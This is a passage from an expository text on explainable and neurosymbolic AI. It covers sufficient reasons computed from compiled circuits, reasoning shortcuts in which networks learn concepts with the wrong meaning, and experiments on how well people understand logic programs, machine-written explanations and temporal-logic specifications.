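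A prediction can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so researchers compute the complete reason, a single formula that combines them all. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) points out that this formula can still be compact. For example, "(a₁ or b₁) and (a₂ or b₂)", continued up to ten pairs, fits on one line but has 1,024 sufficient reasons if all twenty facts are true. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) explains that software can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the size of the circuit if the circuit has a suitable form.

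Even the shortest sufficient reasons can be long. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from 16 votes whether a member of the US House of Representatives was a Republican or a Democrat, and it was right 91 percent of the time. For one Republican, they found 30 sufficient reasons, and the shortest two each contained nine votes. They got a shorter explanation by keeping all his "no" votes fixed and finding the fewest of his seven "yes" votes that were enough for the prediction. Only three were needed, those on a freeze of physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, and crime.

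Reasons can also be short but strange. Darwiche describes a neural network that distinguished images of the digits 0 and 1 with 98.74 percent accuracy. For one image of a 0, three white pixels out of 256 were a sufficient reason. If those three stay white, the network answers "0" whatever the other 253 pixels show, even if they form a perfect 1. No person would accept this as a reason for seeing a 0, but it correctly describes the network and exposes a weakness that isn't apparent from its accuracy.

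The guarantee covers every combination of inputs, even those that never occur, which can make a reason longer than people need. If everyone with good grades also passes the exam, a sufficient reason may still have to mention both. Anchors, a method from the developers of LIME, requires only that the facts make the same decision highly likely, given some distribution over the other inputs. The explanation may be shorter, but it is no longer certain to hold.

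### The cost of compilation

The software has to compile the classifier into a circuit before it can compute any of these reasons efficiently. Shih and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even for naive Bayes classifiers, like the one in the admissions example, so probably no algorithm is fast in every case. For a naive Bayes classifier with n yes-or-no inputs, their method needs at most on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes. The circuit for the 16 votes had 630 nodes, far fewer than the 65,536 possible voting records. Darwiche considers better compilers the main requirement for larger applications. Other researchers avoid compilation and compute sufficient reasons with satisfiability solvers.

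Compilers have since become much faster. In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) tested a new algorithm on 554 problems with 13 to 30 inputs, taken from five Bayesian networks. With a four-hour limit per problem, it solved 492, while the previous best algorithm solved 166. On one problem with 22 inputs, the time fell from almost seven hours to 30 seconds. The resulting circuit had 2,453 nodes and covered about 4.2 million possible inputs. A circuit that size is impractical to read, but users only need to see the reasons that software extracts from it.

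The new algorithm also handles more than two possible decisions, so users can ask why a classifier chose one instead of another. In an example from Zhang and Darwiche, a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate is diagnosed with type 2 of a disease. Changing the blood pressure to normal would be enough to change the diagnosis, but changing the diagnosis to type 0 would require changing at least two results, such as the heart rate to low and the scan to negative.

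Thirty inputs is still few for a relational model. With the predicates Smokes and Friends, ten people give 110 ground atoms, although the difficulty also depends on how the atoms are connected and how many are already known. The circuits are also propositional, so a circuit for Bob and his ten friends contains no general statement about friends. The software has to compile a new circuit to add an eleventh friend.

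## Whether symbols tied to neural networks mean what their names say

An explanation such as "Bob smokes because his friend Anna does" assumes that the predicate Smokes is true of people who smoke. This is reasonable if a person entered the facts, but if a neural network supplies them, it may have learned a concept that doesn't match the predicate's name.

### How networks and rules predict a label together

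Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, survey this problem for neurosymbolic predictors. In these systems, a network maps an input, such as an image, to concepts, and rules map the concepts to a label. The best-known example is DeepProbLog, which adds neural predicates to ProbLog. Its standard test task is to add two handwritten digits, for which one rule is enough:

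```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
```

Here X and Y are images, and `digit` is a neural predicate. For each image, the network outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. DeepProbLog then finds the probability of a sum by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that produce it:

P(sum) = Σ P(first digit is a) × P(second digit is b), over all a and b with a + b = sum

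Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and the second image 0.9 of being a 2 and 0.1 of being a 0. The sum is 5 if the digits are 3 and 2 or 5 and 0, so the probability of a sum of 5 is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

Training adjusts the network to make the correct sum more probable. If the correct sum is 5, about 97 percent of its current probability comes from 3 + 2, so training mainly strengthens that reading, even if the images show a 4 and a 1.

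Developers usually train these systems on labels alone, here the sums, and rely on the rules to guide the network to the right concepts, because paying people to mark every concept in every image is expensive. They often train other systems the same way, including Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth, and Semantic Loss, which applies the rules only during training, as a penalty.

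### Twenty-seven ways to obey a driving rule

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model predicts labels correctly and satisfies its rules, but its concepts have the wrong meaning. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light and may otherwise go. The network outputs whether Pedestrian and RedLight are true, but the training data contain only images and the correct action for each. The table shows three things the network could learn to output.

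| The image shows | Intended | Exchanged | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | neither | neither |
| a pedestrian | Pedestrian | RedLight | RedLight |
| a red light | RedLight | Pedestrian | RedLight |
| both | both | both | RedLight |

All three lead to the correct action for every image. Each is a map from the true pair of concepts to the predicted pair, and we can count the maps that keep every label correct. If the image shows neither a pedestrian nor a red light, the network must predict neither, or the car would stop. In each of the other three cases, it can predict any of the three combinations that make the car stop. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are unintended.

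The number grows quickly with more concepts. Suppose the network also reports green lights, and the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight combinations then means "go" and seven mean "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 maps keep every label correct.

With the original two concepts, the shortcuts disappear if each reported concept can depend only on the true concept of the same name. When there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, both reported concepts must be false. When there is only a pedestrian, RedLight is still false because it can't depend on pedestrians, so Pedestrian must be true for the car to stop. The same argument applies to red lights, so only the intended map remains.

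But this restriction is hard to enforce, because a network that receives the whole image can base its pedestrian output partly on the traffic light. Developers can cut out each object and process it separately, but then a person has to mark the objects or a detector has to find them, and detectors make mistakes.

### Four conditions for shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts that give each combination of concepts one definite reading. If g is a combination of true concepts and α(g) is what the network reports for it, then

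number of shortcuts = (number of learnable maps α with label(α(g)) = label(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

Subtracting 1 excludes the intended map from the count. The count depends on the knowledge in the rules, the training data, the training loss and the class of networks.

Shortcuts can arise only when the rules give several combinations of concepts the same label. If the label in the driving example were the number 2 × Pedestrian + RedLight, with 1 for true and 0 for false, each of the four combinations would have a different label and there would be no shortcuts.

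Whether a symbol means what its name says can depend on the training data. Suppose a model learns to add digits from only two kinds of example, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and reads each image separately. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 maps from images to digits fit the data. One of them reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. If the data also include 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, only the intended map remains. Images of 5 must be read as 5 because 5 + 5 = 10. The sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 5 + 3 = 8 then fix 4 and 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 fixes 2.

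Developers can also add a loss that trains the model to reconstruct each image from its concepts. This rules out maps that assign two different digits to the same concept, since the model can't reproduce both images from one concept. But in the example with two sums, 36 of the 60 maps keep all four digits distinct. One of these is the correct map, so 35 shortcuts remain.

Restricting the class of networks can remove some shortcuts. A network that reads both images at once could report the two digits in the wrong order, which doesn't change their sum. Using the same network on each image separately prevents this. If the training data also contain all pairs of digits, no shortcuts remain, because two images of the same digit have a sum of twice that digit, which identifies it. With the rule "are the two binary digits different?", one shortcut remains even then, because the network can swap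 0 and 1 without changing any answer.

A network can also divide its probability between several readings. In systems that use probabilistic logic, such as DeepProbLog, this needs no separate check, because if the count above is zero, any model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts. The theorem behind this result assumes unlimited data, images that determine the concepts, and concepts that determine the label.

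Real models make some errors, and these can be larger for concepts than for labels. Marconato and colleagues describe a bound by Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth on the digit error in tasks like full digit addition, where one network reads each image separately. With two images, the bound is proportional to the square root of the label error, so making the label error 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times smaller.

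### Why accuracy does not reveal the fault

A model with a shortcut and a model with the intended concepts can predict the same label for every image, even if the data contain every combination of concepts, so test accuracy on similar data can't distinguish them. Marconato and colleagues point out that the shortcut does no harm to someone who only wants accurate labels that obey the rules. It does matter to people who want to read or reuse the concepts.

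Suppose a car has learned the merged map and so reports every pedestrian as a red light. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the car stops and gives a red light as the reason. This explanation follows from the rule and accurately reports what the model computed, but there is no red light. Sufficient reasons, the sets of facts that guarantee a decision, have the same limitation when a network supplies the facts.

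Suppose a company puts the same network in an ambulance, with a rule that the ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. The network labels pedestrians as red lights, so in an emergency the ambulance doesn't stop for them. An engineer could prove from the new rule that the ambulance always stops when Pedestrian is true. The proof would be valid, but Pedestrian is never true, even when someone is in the road.

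Teaching the network a new concept can also fail. If developers add stop signs and a rule to stop for them, the network may treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing, because its RedLight symbol already covers more than red lights.

If some images have concept labels, developers can directly measure how well a model's concepts match them. Without such labels, they can train several models to high accuracy and compare their concepts. If the concepts differ, at least one model has the wrong ones. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, since all the models may have learned the same shortcut.

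If a network has only exchanged its concepts, a person with a few labelled images can correct the names afterwards. This works for the exchanged map in the driving example, but not for the merged one, which does not distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

### Checking the rules before training

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, look for shortcuts in the constraints before anyone trains a model. Their opening example uses images of the digits 0 to 3, and the only known sums are 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Even if each kind of image must get a different digit, eight ways to assign digits to the images satisfy both sums, because there are four ways to read the first pair and each leaves two ways to read the second.

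These shortcuts come from symmetries. For instance, exchanging 1 and 2 leaves both sums correct. Takemura and colleagues prove that if the intended map is the only valid one, no exchange of two values turns a valid map into another. But several maps can be valid even when no such exchange exists. Suppose there are three kinds of image, each with a value one higher than the kind before, and counting returns to 0 after 2. The readings 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 are all valid, but no exchange of two values turns one into another.

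A few well-chosen labels can remove the remaining ambiguity. In the example with eight maps, labeling the images of 0 leaves two maps, and then labeling the images of 1 leaves only the intended one. In the example with three kinds of image, one label is enough.

Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for alternative maps and tested it on eight benchmark tasks. The table shows five of these tasks. The last column counts only maps that give every output a different concept.

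| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two binary digits differ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four digit sums (MNIST-Half) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| More digit sums (MNIST-EvenOdd) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Shapes and colours (Kandinsky) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The program stopped counting at 10,000. For the shapes and the driving task, it used only a few artificial samples in place of the training data. Adding samples can only remove maps, so the full tasks may have far fewer shortcuts.

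The program can also remove shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. One or two such additions were enough for the digit tasks, but the driving task needed 21, as many as it has outputs. Checking that there are no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so probably no algorithm does it quickly in every case. Finding the smallest set of additions that removes all shortcuts is also hard in general.

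### Labels and additional tasks

The most direct remedy is to label concepts as well as outcomes. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get the others wrong.

Editing the rules takes less work when there is a rule to add. If the network recognises the green light, a rule that a light is never red and green at once would stop it from reporting a pedestrian at a green light as a red light. But adding rules to arithmetic would change what addition means.

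Developers can also train the network on several tasks that share concepts. For the examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, additional labels reduce the number of possible maps.

| Labels for each pair of images | Maps that fit |
|---|---|
| sum | 60 |
| sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| sum and product | 4 |
| all three | 1 |

Exchanging 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, changes neither the sum nor the product, so Marconato and colleagues are mistaken when they state that these two tasks leave only the intended map. The comparison removes these exchanges because it depends on the order of the digits. Each additional task needs its own labels, and it may be hard to find a natural task that removes the remaining shortcuts.

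### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a small number of labelled examples to anchor each concept. Their network turns an image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples, and a new image gets a higher probability for a concept the closer its point is to the prototype:

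P(concept c) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d_k²), where d_k is the distance to the prototype of concept k

Training then moves the points so that the predictions obey the rules and the labelled examples stay near the right prototypes. If the images of each concept form their own cluster, one labelled example per concept rules out as many shortcuts as labelling every image would.

They tested the method on a version of digit addition that contains only some of the possible pairs. The table gives the F1 score in percent for the concepts, averaged over the ten digits.

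| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| reconstructing the images | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| spreading predictions over the concepts | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| all three of these | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

In a task with coloured shapes, one labelled example per concept raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 25 to 94 percent. Most of this gain came from the labels rather than the prototypes. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained an ordinary network in advance on the labelled examples and more than 150 altered copies, it scored 91 percent. The same procedure reached only 55 percent on the digits, so the prototypes made a large difference there.

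The method also depends on having a labelled example of each concept. On the shapes, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 to 65 percent when one concept had none, and to 42 percent when two concepts had none.

Results on real driving images were much weaker. With 126 images labelled for 21 concepts, prototypes raised the score from 8 to 16 percent, but scores varied between runs by more than that. The network did merge far fewer concepts than before, but an explanation based on concepts with a score of 16 percent would often be wrong.

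### Rules that a network can satisfy by avoiding them

A network can also satisfy an if-then formula by making the if-part false, since the formula then counts as true by convention. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) removed all the labels for the digit 6 from a set of handwritten digits and gave the network a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning what a 6 looks like, by never classifying an upside-down 6 as a 9.

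DeepProbLog did almost exactly this. It avoided answering 9 for 93.7 percent of the upside-down 6s but recognised none of the upright 6s. Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92.3 percent of the upright 6s. It stores the rules in a matrix, with a row for each rule and columns for the ground atoms and their negations. Each network output corresponds to one ground atom, so when a prediction violates a rule, the penalty applies directly to the outputs that caused the violation.

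DeepStochLog, a related system based on grammars, also worked, recognising 97.7 percent of the 6s. When the researchers removed the labels for 9 instead, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2 percent of the 9s and the matrix method recognised 65.6 percent.

Takemura and Inoue also trained models on the four sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums allow two shortcuts. In one, the model reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. In the other, it reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Then they added the sums 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. The table shows the percentage of digits that each system recognised. NeurASP is another system that combines networks with logic programs.

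| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, digits named in the rules | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, general rule for addition | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A score of 41 percent is about what a model would get by recognising every 0 and 1 and no other digit.

These figures measure how well a model fits its training labels as well as how well it resists shortcuts. Once the data include 0 + 2 = 2, only the intended map gives the correct sums, because 0 is already fixed, which fixes 2, and then 3 and 4. A model that still misreads many digits has therefore failed to fit its training labels.

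The matrix method's rules also contain more information than the general rule for addition. For example, one rule is that if the sum is 5, the images show a 2 and a 3, which almost amounts to labelling the digits. Such rules can help a lot. Between the two versions of NeurASP, naming the digits raised the score from 41.1 to 97.4 percent after the first additional sum. All these experiments used handwritten digits, so they don't show how the method would perform on a task like driving.

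### Expressing uncertainty about concepts

When shortcuts remain, a model can at least indicate which of its concepts are unreliable. Ordinary neurosymbolic predictors tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly. The *bears* method trains several networks in a way that favours different shortcuts. If one network labels every pedestrian as a red light and another labels every red light as a pedestrian, their average gives both concepts a probability of 0.5. The average remains confident about green lights because both networks recognise them correctly. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough in practice.

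A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because many systems treat the concepts as independent once the image is given. Suppose the image shows a pedestrian, and the network gives both Pedestrian and RedLight a probability of 0.5. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is true is 0.25, and the car stops with probability only 0.75. Averaging the two networks above avoids this, because each gives stopping a probability of 1. Another method, NeSyDM, uses one network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones.

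Neither method gives the concepts their intended meaning, but the uncertainty shows where labels would help most. Developers who ask people to label only the most uncertain concepts need fewer labels than if they chose concepts by an ordinary predictor's confidence.

### Learned rules and foundation models

Many models in statistical relational learning also learn their rules from data, which allows more shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues describe a task where a model must output 1 if the sum of two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. In the training data, an even digit never comes before an odd one. A model could reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then learn to subtract the second number from the first. This gives the right answer for every training example, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. The rule is wrong even though the concepts are sensible, so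 labelling the concepts doesn't guarantee that a model learns the right rule.

Foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of text and images, might supply better concepts. A model that has learned to match many images with captions probably has to distinguish common colours and shapes. Developers already use such models to label concepts automatically. However, Marconato and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models that process both images and text failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Such errors would pass into the labels and then into the predictor.

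Language models can also produce symbols with the wrong meaning. In another 2025 study that Marconato and colleagues cite, researchers asked language models to solve tasks by naming the relevant concepts and writing a program that uses them. The models sometimes achieved high accuracy even when the concepts they named didn't match the input. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but it doesn't come from ambiguity in fixed rules.

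Researchers also use the term "reasoning shortcut" when a model answers a question without going through the intended steps. For example, someone might ask in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. A model could answer "Bloemfontein" because the question mentions the Orange Free State, without working out that the author is Tolkien. No one yet knows whether foundation models have reasoning shortcuts in the stricter sense, because the existing theory covers only systems in which a network outputs concepts and a separate set of rules uses them.

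## How well people understand logical models

A logical model helps its readers only if they can use what they read, even if every predicate means what its name suggests. In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed a way to test this by distinguishing three kinds of learner. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who have only studied the training data. A program that learns readable formulas for a Markov logic network is therefore a strong learner, but whether it is ultra-strong depends on how well people perform after studying those formulas.

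Thirty years later, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, found no documented attempt to meet the ultra-strong criterion. They thought the main obstacle was the lack of a measure, and they took one from the reading tests that schoolchildren sit. The comprehensibility of a program is the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the program briefly, without looking at it again. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned this into a comparison between two groups of people:

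explanatory effect = mean score after studying the machine's explanation − mean score after studying examples alone

An explanation is beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative, provided the difference is statistically significant. The difference measures what people can do, unlike the students' ratings in the Yelp study.

### Family relations and invented chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues first looked at what makes a program easy to understand. They gave short logic programs to 78 cognitive science students who had all taken a course in the programming language Prolog. Each program defined a family relation but called it `p`. In one program, `p1` holds for two people if the first is the father or mother of the second, and `p` holds if two steps of `p1` lead from the first person to the second. So `p1` means "parent" and `p` means "grandparent". The students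 answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p` holds for two particular people, and suggested a name for `p`.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Mean score with correct name | Mean score with wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

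Students who recognised the relation answered more questions correctly. This may only mean that the same students were good at both tasks, since asking them to think of a name for the relation before answering did not help. "Ancestor" has a short program but was the hardest relation, because some of the rules that define `p` also refer back to `p`. Every student also saw it last, so tiredness may have contributed.

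Muggleton and colleagues report that students understood programs more easily when the rules used the familiar names `father` and `mother` instead of `q1` and `q2`. Shortening a program helped much less. Defining "great-grandparent" takes eight rules without the helper predicate `p1` and three with it, but the shorter version raised scores only in the most difficult condition, where the gain was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

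The short version of "grandfather" contains a mistake, at least as printed in the paper. Its main rule, `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y)`, makes X any parent of Y's father, which includes grandmothers and leaves out grandfathers on the mother's side. If the students saw this version, "grandfather" was the wrong name for it, which may be one reason so few of them gave that answer.

A second experiment, with 43 other students, tested Michie's criterion itself. The researchers disguised the grandparent problem as a problem in invented chemistry, and Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, learned four rules for it from examples. Twenty-two students tried to find the rules from the same examples and took a test, then saw Metagol's rules and took an equivalent test. The other 21 did an unrelated task, then saw the rules without trying to find them first.

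Only one of the 22 students found the correct rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. The group that saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33. Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

The effect falls to 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 points when measured between separate groups, as in the later definition, or to 2.33 if the student who found the rules is included. The starting score is also suspiciously low, since five of the seven questions had a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get 2.5 of them right on average. Many students probably chose not to guess, which would exaggerate how much they learned from the rules. But 5.24 is far above what guessing would give.

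### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. Ai and colleagues showed this in 2020 with the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A learning system produced a strategy for positions that the player can win in one, two or three moves:

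- **One move:** make the winning move.
- **Two moves:** make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free.
- **Three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair and that leads, after your opponent has blocked it, to a position you can win in two moves.

The researchers recruited 90 adults online and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. All of them practised on example positions and saw the correct answers, and half also received explanations in words and pictures. The group with explanations did better afterwards than the group without on positions that take two moves to win (p = 0.028), but the groups did not differ on one-move positions. On three-move positions, the group with explanations did worse after studying them than before (p = 0.005).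 A standard correction for testing three kinds of position would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, so the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit.

Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues think that the adults already knew the game too well to improve, and that the explanations overwhelmed the middle-school pupils.

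They account for the Island Game results with what they call a cognitive window, which has two limits. One concerns learning. They assume that people learn a strategy by searching among possible strategies, as a rule-learning program does. If a program has n rules, each built from one of m templates with at most j conditions, and there are p predicates to choose from, the number of possible programs is about

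mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

The learning system used four templates, two predicates and at most two conditions, so each extra rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. There are 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. On this account, an explanation does harm if its program comes from a larger space than people can search. Judging by participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the online group could manage about two rules and a group of students about four. The three-move strategy needs seven rules, and no participant described it well.

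The other limit is that an explanation helps only if applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem with just the basic rules of the game. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort by counting the symbols a person has to keep in mind. For example, a board with nine squares counts as 10, and working out one legal move from it counts as 34. In a one-move position, applying the explanation takes as much effort as looking for the winning move, so it doesn't help. It does help in a two-move position, because counting pairs saves the player from thinking through the opponent's replies.

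The window fits all three results, but the researchers estimated the limits of two and four rules from the same experiment that the window is supposed to explain. The theory also assumes examples without noise, so it doesn't yet cover rules with exceptions.

### The order of teaching

If people can take in only a few rules at a time, teaching a long program in parts should help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* using merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. A learner that already has a definition of merging needs three more rules for sorting, while one without it needs five.

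The participants had no background in programming. They used a balance to compare pieces of fruit and arranged them by weight. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. In each group, some received explanations of merging based on learned rules, but nobody received an explanation of sorting. The score was the rank correlation between a participant's arrangement and the correct one, so an answer with one item out of place could still earn most of the marks, as with the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, which scores 0.66.

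People who learned merging before sorting became better at sorting than people who learned merging afterwards. Some rediscovered the strategy of dividing the list into parts without being taught it. Those who also received explanations of merging adapted their sorting strategies and performed better. The order in which people learn the parts of a model can therefore affect how well they understand it, even if the order does not change what the model computes.

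### Explanations written by language models

In the earlier experiments, experts wrote the templates that turned learned rules into English. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models write the explanations instead. The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible fault locations as evenly as possible. With eight locations, a split into four and four provides 1 bit of information, two and six provides 0.81 bits, and one and seven provides 0.54 bits. Participants chose a first test and received a score based on the information it provided, scaled so that the best available test always scored 1.

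An inductive logic programming system learned the strategy as a set of logic programs. Two language models specialised in code described the programs in English, and a third model combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, graded the resulting explanations higher than the templates that experts had written for the earlier experiments on games and sorting. The researchers checked the top quarter and used only the explanations they judged correct. Some highly rated explanations contained a critical error because they did not account for the structure of the circuit.

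The study recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. All practised on circuits and saw whether their answers were right. 40 received no explanation, 62 read explanations from language models, and 42 read short texts by experts. Participants then solved 15 problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list, all of which call for the same strategy. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

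A further exploratory analysis covered only the 56 people who had done better on their first problem. Among them, those who read the experts' texts scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on circuits than those without explanations (p = 0.046), and about one standard deviation higher than those who read the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). Scores did not differ significantly between those who read the language models' explanations and those who had none (p = 0.75). The three groups averaged fewer than 20 people each, so the size of the advantage from the experts' texts is very uncertain.

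Ai and colleagues suspect that the language models' explanations were too long for the task. The experts' texts were brief and focused on the main decision rule. The grading instructions rewarded depth and detail, among other things, and the grades did not reflect the effort of reading a long explanation. The models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may write more suitable explanations, but the grades in this study would not have shown that, because they did not predict what people learned.

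### Checking a specification

People who read a model to find out whether it is safe have to judge everything that its formulas allow. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true at different times. Its formulas can serve as instructions for robots, and researchers have often called them interpretable.

Participants oversaw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without meeting a red player. Each specification limited what the blue team could do, and participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win. Suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag within 30 steps and to stay away from red throughout. Many winning plans satisfy it, but the specification is invalid because blue could also satisfy it by reaching the flag and never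 returning.

The 62 participants included members of the public and researchers who work with formal logic. Each judged 30 specifications, choosing from three answers: the specification was valid, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan that satisfied it would lose. They were right 45 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. But someone who always answered "valid" would have been right about 50 percent of the time, because half of the specifications were valid.

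Participants tended to answer that a specification was valid. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. This habit is worrying in someone who checks a system for safety, because the specifications they approve by mistake are the dangerous ones.

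Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 who knew formal methods well were highly confident whether right or wrong, although familiarity with formal methods correlated only moderately with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28).

Siu and colleagues also presented specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main difficulty.

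The researchers also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with interpretability. In 25 of them, the authors claimed that people could interpret the formulas. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support, and none reported an experiment in which anyone else tried to read the formulas.

### Making readers show their work

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them look for more might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this in a follow-up study with 55 people and a similar game. Two groups had to draw paths for the robot before they answered. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three winning paths that satisfied it, and to call it invalid, they had to draw one losing path that satisfied it. In one of these groups, software also checked whether each path satisfied the specification. A control group only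 gave answers.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, which was 50 percent because there were two possible answers. Their accuracy did not differ significantly, even though drawing paths took almost twice as long. The figures leave out eight people who gave up.

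The drawings help explain why the exercise failed. Without feedback, 34 percent of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn correct paths than people who answered correctly. Those who answered wrongly had understood what the formulas permitted well enough to find three ways to win, but they took these as proof that the robot could not lose. Three examples can't prove that, however carefully chosen. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to lose.

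### Earlier studies of formal languages

Trained readers make similar mistakes in other formal languages. Siu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s by Rick Vinter and others with computer scientists who knew Z, a language for specifying software. These readers often applied the habits of everyday language instead of the rules of logic. For instance, they tended to treat a case as relevant to a rule because it used the same words. They also reasoned informally about real things that a specification referred to. Years of experience predicted their accuracy better than their type of training did.

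In a later study of Z, Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer tested students taking a specification course. The students were right 89 percent of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79 percent about logical implications and 63 percent about incomplete operations. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer were more optimistic than Vinter, but the students scored lower on questions that required more than recall.

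*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examines linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the language in the capture-the-flag experiments. Students and researchers who knew the language translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. They made by far the most errors when translating English into formulas. The operator "until" often caused trouble. "x until y" guarantees that y will eventually happen, but some people read it as if y might never happen. Someone with this misconception may write "x until y, and eventually y", which is correct but redundant, so a correct formula does not prove that its writer understands the operator.

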